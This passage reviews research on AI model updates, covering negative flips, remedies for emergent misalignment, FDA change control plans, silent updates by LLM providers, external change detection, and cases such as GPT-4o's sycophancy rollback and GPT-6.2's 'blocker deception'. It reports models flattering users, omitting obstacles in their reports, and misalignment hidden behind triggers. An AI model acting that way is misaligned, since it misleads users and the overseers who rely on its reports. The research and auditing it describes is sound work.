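Updates also cause ordinary mistakes. A *negative flip* is an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of test items. If an update corrects 50 answers out of 1,000 and makes 30 correct ones wrong, its negative flip rate is 3%, although accuracy rises by two percentage points.

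In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked old and new versions of two open models the same 2,000 exam-style questions, ten times each. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, but the new model did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. The median change on these questions was nine answers in ten, far too large to be noise. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while results changed on 21% of the questions. The new Llama was worse at physics, and the new Qwen was worse at law.

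In a test that shuffled the version labels, Qwen's 254 losses were within the range expected by chance. But judging by the figures, the shuffling seems to have left the number of changed questions the same. If so, the test could show only whether gains outnumbered losses.

Most developers ask each question once. For Llama, that method missed 42% of the questions on which results had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question would be enough for good reliability.

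In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update (negative flips), using six pairs of versions. They found no signal that worked best for every task and update. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions. For code and harder maths, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer often helped.

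### Remedies and what they cost

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to prevent emergent misalignment during training. One adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda D_{\text{KL}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the new examples, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another remedy is to mix in general instruction data as a stand-in for the model's earlier training. The table gives the average reduction in misaligned answers across the four flawed datasets.

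| Remedy | Reduction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changes in outputs | 92% | The model could not learn arithmetic with redefined symbols (0–1% correct, against 30–38% with ordinary training) |
| Penalty on changes in internal activations | 2% | Little effect on harmless tasks |
| 5% extra instruction data, chosen at random | 87% | More incoherent answers on two of the four datasets |
| 5% extra instruction data, chosen to counter misalignment | 94% | The developer must first score the candidate data with several models |
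| Adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the parameters learn to offset it | 97% | In reinforcement learning on maths, accuracy reached 38–66% instead of 91% |

Penalizing changes in the model's outputs worked well, while penalizing changes in its activations did almost nothing, so it matters how a developer measures the distance a model has moved. The output penalty also has to be kept during later training. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which misalignment returned after only a little further training without it, so a later update trained without the penalty could undo the protection from an earlier one.

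Choosing the extra data carefully looks like the best general option, but most of these figures come from single runs, and the team did not measure whether the remedies preserve refusals of harmful requests. When models were trained on harmless maths problems, *RefusalGuard*, which restricts the update itself, preserved much more of their safety than ordinary fine-tuning did. Its drawback is clearer in a test with harmful data, where maths accuracy was 63.5% with it and 72.5% without it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify updates with a proof instead of relying on average results, but so far only for small networks or single layers.

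**Stopping early** needs no extra data. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models several times during training and looked for the last safe copy. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, a safe copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two it had learned 75% and 87%. They couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the usual value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, but none gave clearly better behaviour at the same training error. Accepting a slightly less complete fix therefore seems more promising than looking for a better schedule.

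**Preventing negative flips** has its own drawbacks. *MUSCLE* (2024) describes an adapter, a small trained add-on, that makes a new version agree more often with the old one where the old one was right. It cut negative flips by up to 40%, mostly without losing the new version's gains, and helped most when the two versions were similar in accuracy. The method in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) protects an image classifier's accuracy on existing categories but can reduce it on newly added ones. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. The old model got some of these wrong that the new one would have answered correctly, so only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points.

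Testing the final version in full can stop a damaged model from reaching users, though it does not prevent damage during training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that complete re-evaluation is often impractical because of cost, delay or missing data. The amount of work varies widely between tests. Cao and colleagues needed 288 short answers per model to measure refusals. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues covers eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 items, many of which need ten answers each, and two other models grade every answer. None of these studies measured how many bad updates full testing would stop in practice.

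Even thorough testing can miss misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on a dataset that was 5% incorrect, it scored 0% on their misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was already more active, which gave an earlier warning than its answers did. Domingues and colleagues also report that some remedies only hide misalignment, which reappears when a prompt resembles the training data or contains another trigger.

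Inspecting the training data is no substitute for testing the fine-tuned model. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned.

### What this means for scheduled and reactive updates

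These experiments vary the content and breadth of the training data, but not who planned the update or when, so none compares a scheduled retraining with a reactive fine-tune. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of AI systems that keep changing themselves, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) call for tests that follow a system through successive updates, which would come closer to making that comparison. Two training runs with the same starting model, data and settings should have the same range of side effects, whatever prompted them, so timing can matter only through its effect on the data and the testing.

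A reactive fix usually has less varied data. That is not always a disadvantage, since in Cao and colleagues' experiments the narrow maths problems usually did less harm than the broad instruction data. The behaviour that all the examples teach may matter more than their variety. In the poison-control fix, the examples show the model answering questions about toxins. They resemble the instruction data more than the maths problems because the model always helps. Urgency adds to the risk if engineers have no time to check the answers for mistakes or to run tests beyond the original complaint.

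A large scheduled retrain can include plenty of old data, which reduces forgetting, but it changes far more at once. Hundreds of answers may get worse while the average score improves, as with Qwen. A schedule gives the developer time to look for those losses, which the average alone will not reveal.

### What to test after a small fix

The developer of the poison-control fix would naturally check that the model now answers questions about antidotes. The experiments point to several further tests on the exact snapshot that will go live:

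- **Harmful requests on many subjects.** The loss of refusals in these experiments was often large enough for a short test to catch. At the lowest rate for Llama-3.1-8B after instruction data, 34%, a model would comply with about 17 of 50 harmful requests.
- **Ordinary open-ended questions.** These are needed as well because Rao and colleagues found that a standard benchmark of harmful requests gave no strong sign of emergent misalignment, which appears mainly in answers to innocent questions.
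- **The old and new versions side by side.** The developer could ask both the same everyday questions, at least three times each, and read the answers that got worse. Results by subject matter more here than the average.
- **Qualities that the usual score leaves out.** For a model that writes programs, this includes the security of the code as well as whether it runs.

If engineers retrain a model because it failed one of these tests, they need to repeat all the tests, since changing even the random seed can alter the results.

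The experiments give developers little reason to skip these tests just because a fix used little computing power. Cao and colleagues used the same number of examples and training steps for each dataset, yet Llama-3.1-8B complied with at least 34% of harmful requests after one kind of data and at most 1.4% after another. In GPT-4o, about 120 examples largely reversed the misalignment that 6,000 had caused. Laws that use compute to decide whether a modified model needs new scrutiny would treat all these updates as negligible. The change in a model's outputs is a more relevant measure, but researchers disagree about how well it predicts forgetting. Sheng and Lu cite one study that found it a strong and consistent predictor and another that found its value limited.

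## Audits of public records: how often updates are planned, disclosed and traceable

The experiments on side effects compared models that researchers had trained and could inspect. A hospital or a chatbot's customer usually has only the model's answers and what companies and regulators publish. Readers of the published records on medical devices can learn which companies have planned for updates, but rarely whether those companies made any. Outsiders can often detect that a language model has changed, but they can seldom tell what changed or why.

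### How many medical devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) among AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had one. FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023, so the 794 include some devices authorised before then.

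The team also found that public records listed the planned modifications for 90% of plans, the modification protocol for 83%, the arrangements for notifying users for 74% and the impact assessment for 72%. All four were public for 72% of plans. FDA sees the whole plan before authorising it, so details missing from the public record may still be in the plan, but a hospital can't use the record to check what the company agreed to. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a review of the guiding principles, FDA recommends that public summaries cover the planned modifications, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear about changes.

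Among plans that described how users would be notified, 70% would use changes to the labelling or instructions for use, 33% messages in the software and 30% direct letters or emails to users. Just over half combined at least two methods. A radiologist who doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss an update announced only there.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers 34 radiology devices with such plans, using records up to April 2026. The reviewers scored each device's public documents out of 8 for completeness. Scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. Retraining on new data was among the most common planned changes, but the public summaries contained no drift threshold that would trigger it and no arrangements for continuous monitoring. A hospital can therefore learn that a company may retrain its model, but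 not whether it will do so on a set date or in response to drift.

The counts conflict. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) reports plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, the highest share in any of the counts. The radiology review found 22 more in 2025 in that specialty alone. The total of 50 is more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found for all specialties over three years. Either somebody miscounted or the studies defined a plan differently. FDA's records may be part of the problem, since its database and the individual device summaries did not match for nine of the 34 radiology devices, and the reviewers had to settle those cases by hand.

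### Why so few, and what happened under them

One explanation is that the plans are new. MiRa Jacobs, who directs digital health policy at FDA, described them as in their early stages, according to Citeline's *PCCPs, International Harmonization, Nutrition Labels And More AI Updates From FDLI*. The radiology figures fit this explanation, because about two-thirds of those plans date from 2025, the first year after FDA's final guidance. If newness is the main reason, the share should keep rising.

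The study of 2024 devices suggests instead that manufacturers are unsure how to put a plan into practice, but this is an inference from the low numbers, and no manufacturers were asked. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, which makes inexperience a less convincing explanation. They conclude that there are "unidentified barriers".

They also call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity", but that depends on whether companies want to retrain their models. Afdideh and colleagues note that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, and a company that doesn't expect to change its model has little reason to write a plan. Some companies do make changes, though. In 2024, 20 of the 159 AI devices that went through the 510(k) process used the special 510(k), which is for changes to a company's own device.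 A plan also avoids a substantial wait, as the median time from submission to clearance for 510(k) devices that year was 151 days.

These counts don't show how many updates companies have made under their plans, or whether the new versions worked better. Companies keep that evidence in their own quality systems. A rare published case is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under the software's plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. FDA recommends both comparisons, but one published update provides little evidence about the unpublished ones.

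Afdideh and colleagues point out that FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual degradation either, because such degradation is not a reportable event. A model could therefore become slightly worse with each update without leaving any public trace.

### What language model providers disclose

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get without a matching public disclosure. The change can be to the model's parameters or anything around them, such as a safety filter. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about what an outsider can find in public documents and through ordinary access to the API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model. They applied it to nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and used four further questions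 for seven hosts that serve other companies' models.

| What an outsider can find | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| A changelog | 8 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to stay on one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Safety-relevant changes flagged in the changelog | 2 |
| A list of which snapshot each redirectable name points to | 2 |
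| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

Companies published many safety results, but customers could not connect those results to the model they were using. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 has detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI does not state in the card which snapshot produced the results. Only Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated, and it gets only partial credit because some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

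The last row of the table is zero even for exact names, because the customer has to trust the company about what is running under that name. Among the hosts, Replicate comes closest to solving this. It keeps old versions available and identifies each one by a *hash*, a short string computed from the version's files. If the files change, so does the hash. An evaluator who notes the hash can return to the same version later.

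DeepSeek's API identifier deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024. Over nineteen months, DeepSeek released ten documented models under that name, about one every two months. It listed them in its public notes, but customers' tests still went out of date.

One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently. This matters most for the overall ranking, where small judgements can change the order. OpenAI has the most points, 23 out of 37, but Cohere has a slightly higher share of the points available to it because two questions about chatbots did not apply. The paper gives both three and four as the number of companies that document changes in the behaviour of existing models. The zeros are more reliable, since Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting them.

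### Three proposed triggers

Laws and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing such words with three measurable triggers:

| Trigger | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores move past a set limit, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability appears | Evaluate the model again in full |
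| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
| Component change | The company alters a system prompt, filter, routing rule or tool | Log the change publicly within a fixed period |

The weekend fix for the poison-control service, which fell below nearly every compute threshold, could set off the first trigger because it changes what the model refuses. If the developer had rewritten the system prompt instead, it would have to log the change, and would need to do more only if the model's answers changed enough. To check this, it would have to run the fixed set of prompts after every update, scheduled or not. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numbers only as illustrations, but this regular testing may be the most useful effect of their proposal, whatever limits are chosen.

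Abraham and Bucknall accept that developers would optimise for the fixed prompts, as they can with any reused test set. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving private ones to trusted outsiders, and expect either measure to reduce the problem but not remove it. The component trigger avoids the problem because it has no test to optimise for, but it relies on the company to report its own changes honestly.

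Outside testing could check that honesty, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that might cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall therefore also want legal protection for good-faith testing for research, auditing or governance.

### Measuring served models from outside

The best-known early attempt to track a deployed model was a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. They gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions, including whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the share of these primes that GPT-4 identified correctly fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse.

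AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* explains why the study was wrong to conclude that GPT-4 had become worse at identifying prime numbers. Every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither was working out whether a number was prime. On an equal mix of primes and composites, both would have scored about 50%. The study had found a change in behaviour but no loss of ability. It also compared versions that OpenAI had labelled as different, so it didn't test whether outsiders could spot an unannounced update.

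Later methods dropped the question of better or worse and ask only whether the model's answers still come from the same distribution. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour and asked for one token in reply. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its likeliest tokens. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the team compared averages from two neighbouring periods of 24 samples:

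$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods. In laboratory tests on deliberately altered models, the method had a ROC-AUC of 0.915 for telling changed models from unchanged ones. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

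The team had no record of the true changes on live services, so it set a much stricter standard there. It reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically moved by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule would probably miss many small fine-tunes that the laboratory version caught. Over more than four months, the team flagged 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Thirty-four of these were in models whose parameters are public, where a customer might expect the hosted copy to stay the same.

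*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting model changes from output text alone, because only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned token probabilities. The method uses prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable. With randomness set to its minimum, an unchanged model still returns sometimes one token and sometimes the other, while even a tiny change to its parameters tends to make it return the same one every time.

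A few samples can mislead, however. If an unchanged model picks each of two tokens half the time, three answers in a row will match with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

so a rule that raised an alarm whenever one token went missing would be wrong about a quarter of the time. The team averages over five prompts instead, which gave a ROC-AUC of 0.90 in the laboratory. On live services it also required a shift to last at least four days. Eight of 53 services changed in this way within 23 days. One of the eight matched an entry in the changelog of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different and larger one.

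### Error rates and look-alike versions

False alarms matter more in monitoring than in a one-off test. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for hosts that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor sends 200 prompts, uses a local copy of the advertised model to measure how unlikely each reply is, and counts the replies that remain too unlikely after allowing for harmless differences in settings. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. That is low enough for a single audit, but daily audits at that rate would produce about 25 false alarms a year for one service.

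The test's success depended heavily on which model the researchers swapped in. When a model from another family answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 99% of the time. The detection rate fell to between 0% and 69%, depending on the setup, when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model. Tracking updates involves this harder case, because a developer that moves a tenth of its traffic to a new version is mixing two closely related models. The auditor also needs the advertised model's parameters, so most commercial chatbots can't be checked this way. The older test in Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, also needs a local copy. In the *API-TAIL* comparison, an adapted version of that test never detected a 10% substitution once the researchers had calibrated it to tolerate the same harmless differences.

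Anyone building a detector also has to decide what counts as a change. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes a detector for model switches mid-conversation. When set to a 5% error rate, it wrongly flagged 2–7% of 340 honest sessions. One of its scoring methods, based on word probabilities, also raised an alarm every time the researchers changed only the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Another, based on a trained classifier, is meant to react only to a different model.

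*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and accumulates evidence before it reports a change. In controlled tests, it detected a new model version, a switch to lower-precision parameters and a change of serving software at the next check. On live services, it correctly flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, although the model had not been updated. Parasail confirmed that one of its machines had failed and that it had moved to another hardware supplier.

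Information from the provider can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI used to return a "system fingerprint" with each answer and advised developers to treat a new value as a sign of a changed system. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Even the steadiest dated snapshot returned 37 different values, but this doesn't prove that its behaviour changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI services in 2025 and flagged no changes. The fingerprint seems to vary with so many details of the servers that a real update would be hard to pick out.

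Ristea and Mavroudis describe *attestation*, a more reliable alternative to the statistical tests. The provider runs the model inside protected hardware, which signs each answer together with a record of the exact parameters and settings. Any update changes this record, which a customer can check without seeing the model. Attestation requires the provider to cooperate and pay for the equipment, whereas anyone allowed to send prompts can run the statistical tests. However, a dishonest provider could evade those tests by recognising the monitoring prompts and continuing to send the old answers.

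### Can an outsider tell a scheduled update from a reactive one?

A detector can date a change, but it usually can't show whether the change was planned. Changes at regular intervals suggest a schedule, and a change two days after a public complaint suggests a repair, but a scheduled release can also follow a complaint by coincidence. Parasail's change was a reaction to a problem unrelated to the model, and only the company's reply revealed this. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes in 2025, two did not answer and two said they could not share details.

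Under FDA's reporting rule for corrections to medical devices, a serious reactive fix should leave an official record of why the update was made. A routine retrain under an authorised plan may leave only a new device identifier and a line in the labelling. A researcher who counted updates from official reports would therefore overestimate the proportion that were repairs rather than scheduled retrains.

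The public log that Abraham and Bucknall propose would record what changed and when. It could also record what prompted the change and whether the company had written the tests beforehand. A company could still describe an embarrassing repair as routine maintenance, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. The claim about the tests is easier to verify. If the company published a hash of its test plan before training began, it could release the plan afterwards, and anyone could check that the pass marks had not changed.

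## Case reports: four updates from decision to aftermath

Developers have published enough about a few updates for an outsider to follow events from the decision to the aftermath. Four of these are an upgrade to a lung-disease test, two changes to ChatGPT in 2025, and OpenAI's release of two models in November 2026.

### Fibresolve: an upgrade under an authorised plan

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses a chest CT scan and reports either "suggestive of IPF" (idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis) or "inconclusive". Doctors sometimes need a surgical biopsy to tell IPF from more than 200 other diseases of the lung tissue. FDA authorised the first version in 2024. In FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, reviewers found a "small probable benefit" but disagreed with the study's main pass marks, which judged sensitivity and specificity against different standards and so favoured the device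 on both measures. They also required a further study after release, because the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not resemble modern ones.

The company developed version 2 to use newer methods and more information than version 1, which analyses only the scan. It was not responding to a schedule or a complaint. Version 2 adds a second model, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out), and combines the two models' results. If any of those details is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

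The authorised plan allows three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the scan. The public summary from FDA (2025) lists age, sex and lung function tests as possible inputs, so the agency had agreed to roughly this update in advance. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* dates the plan to the original authorisation, but FDA's review of the original device does not mention one. FDA says it cleared the plan as an addition on 7 November 2025, 24 days after receiving the application.

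The date matters because in 2025 company researchers published work on a version of Fibresolve with extra inputs, so they may have had a working prototype when they wrote the plan. Planning from a prototype would be legitimate and would probably make the plan more realistic, but it is easier than specifying an update before anyone knows whether it will work.

Version 2 had to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and it could not be more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either, a margin the company had set in its protocol beforehand. The company trained both versions on the same group of patients, none of whom were among the 300 test patients. About half of the test scans had slices too thick for the device's approved use, so the results for the other 137 matter most.

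| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, 137 thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity, 137 thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Across all 300 patients, the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, and for specificity from −0.5 to +3.7 points. Both lower limits are well above −10 points, so version 2 passed.

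It is less clear that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed about only 10 patients. The totals imply that version 2 was right on eight of them and version 1 on the other two, which gives a negative flip rate of 0.7%. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The paper gives a p-value of 1.00, but that seems to come from testing whether the versions flag equally many patients (each flagged 63), rather than whether one is right more often.

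The test also has some weaknesses as a safeguard. Ten points is about a quarter of version 1's sensitivity. Because the plan compares each new version with the one before, the main protection against a gradual decline over several updates would be the 30% floor. On the thin-slice scans, the interval for version 2's specificity goes down to 76%, so the data do not rule out a true value below the 80% target. FDA had raised the same concern about version 1.

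Version 1's original study used the same 300 test patients. Reusing them once probably does little harm, but the test set will become less trustworthy if the company keeps using it. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, so they can't show how version 2 performs on today's scanners. FDA's required study could help show this if it covers version 2.

The paper appeared in July 2026, and IMVARIA's chief executive is one of its authors. AccessGUDID's *DEVICE* (2026), an entry in the US register of medical devices, lists version 1.0 as on sale in April. The entry does not show whether any hospital has moved to version 2.

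### GPT-4o: four days from release to rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was routine. By then the company had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT in about a year, each combining many small changes that engineers had first tested separately. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, this update was meant to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective. Instead the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

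OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. If signal $i$ gives an answer the score $r_i$ and has weight $w_i$, the total is roughly

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, though each change had looked beneficial by itself.

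OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release. Automated tests of areas such as maths, coding and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. In a small live trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the good results from users.

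The live trial could hardly have caught this problem, because its measures included thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, and the new training rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please users would score well on such measures. The expert testers' impressions did not depend on users' approval, and Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was letting the other tests outweigh those impressions. That is easier to see in hindsight, though. If the testers also felt uneasy about many updates that turned out fine, blocking a launch whenever they felt uneasy would have stopped many good updates.

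OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a problem lasting a few days could affect many of them.

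OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Its first explanation was short, and Willison had called it "relatively thin". The second, on 2 May, promised several changes:

- Sycophancy tests would become part of the launch process.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability and hallucination (making things up) could block a launch even if the scores looked good.
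- Some updates would go to volunteers for early testing.
- The company would give more weight to hands-on testing and improve its automated tests and live trials.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### GPT-5: a repair for conversations about distress

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it said it was still working on tests for conversations about mental and emotional distress. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model to handle such conversations better. This was a reactive update, because OpenAI began it to correct answers it knew were falling short, but it was not rushed. More than 170 clinicians helped over several months by writing model answers, rating responses or advising on the approach.

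OpenAI used written guides to good and bad answers both to train the model and to measure the result. It did not publish a score that the new version had to reach. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that the update cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. The table shows the reduction in each of the three kinds of test behind that claim, with the automated figures calculated from the scores before and after the update.

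| Subject | Automated tests, against August's GPT-5 | Live conversations, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 95% | about 80% | 42% |

The largest reductions are in the two new automated tests. On the one for psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93%. But OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly. That is a good way to check a repair, but it favours the new version in a comparison, because the tests concentrate on the old version's weaknesses and may miss new ones. Conversations that testers had designed to make the October model fail would also have been useful.

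The figures for live conversations avoid that problem but are hard to measure because the relevant conversations are so rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector finds 90 of those 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. It would then flag about 10,000 messages by mistake, and fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in method can have a large effect on its numbers. Its figure for self-harm also reflects other safeguards introduced around the same time, so the new parameters may not account for all of the improvement.

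The clinicians rated more than 1,800 answers, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had already replaced as the default. Some of the 39–52% improvement may therefore have come from that earlier change rather than from the October update. heise's *ChatGPT* found it unclear why OpenAI had switched to a different comparison. The clinicians also belonged to OpenAI's network of advisers. They agreed with each other on 71–77% of answers, which is modest. Two raters who each called half of the answers undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time.

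Despite these problems, I think the update probably did what it was meant to do. All three kinds of evidence show large changes in the intended direction. The headline figure makes the size of the improvement look much more certain than it is.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is more useful for checking side effects, because it names the two versions it compares and covers subjects that the update was not about. Scores rose in 10 of the 11 older categories of forbidden content and in all four tests of resistance to jailbreaks. The score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925, which could be chance.

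The new version also did slightly worse on a test of 4,000 factual questions. Its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%, which is roughly 120 more wrong answers. That increase is probably too large to be due to chance. It looks like a side effect similar to those researchers have produced in fine-tuning experiments, though the addendum does not establish the cause. Much better answers to people in crisis seem to justify a small loss of factual accuracy, but without the addendum nobody outside the company would have known about the loss.

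OpenAI published these results on 27 October, 24 days after the new version went live. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes mental health tests with simulated users who try to provoke bad answers. The October repair therefore led to tests that later updates had to undergo, whether scheduled or unplanned.

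### GPT-6.2: new instructions instead of new parameters

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, as successors to models from the previous few months. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this on a page headed "Blocker Deception".

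An omission like this can do more damage than an obvious failure. Suppose a manager asks the model to add up sales from four regional offices and one file is missing. If the model reports the problem, the manager finds the file, but if it returns a total for three offices without comment, the manager may put the wrong figure in the accounts.

OpenAI says the instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The model's parameters stayed the same, so this was not a permanent update. Such a change is quick to undo and avoids the risk of forgetting. It can still affect other behaviour, so it also needs testing, but the tests can focus on one product.

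The drawback is that the tendency is still in the model. A company that uses GPT-6.2 in its own software would not automatically get the instructions OpenAI wrote for Codex, and would have to write and test its own. A later edit to the Codex instructions could also accidentally weaken the fix. OpenAI used the same kind of measure on the Sunday night of the GPT-4o incident, but only until it could restore the old model.

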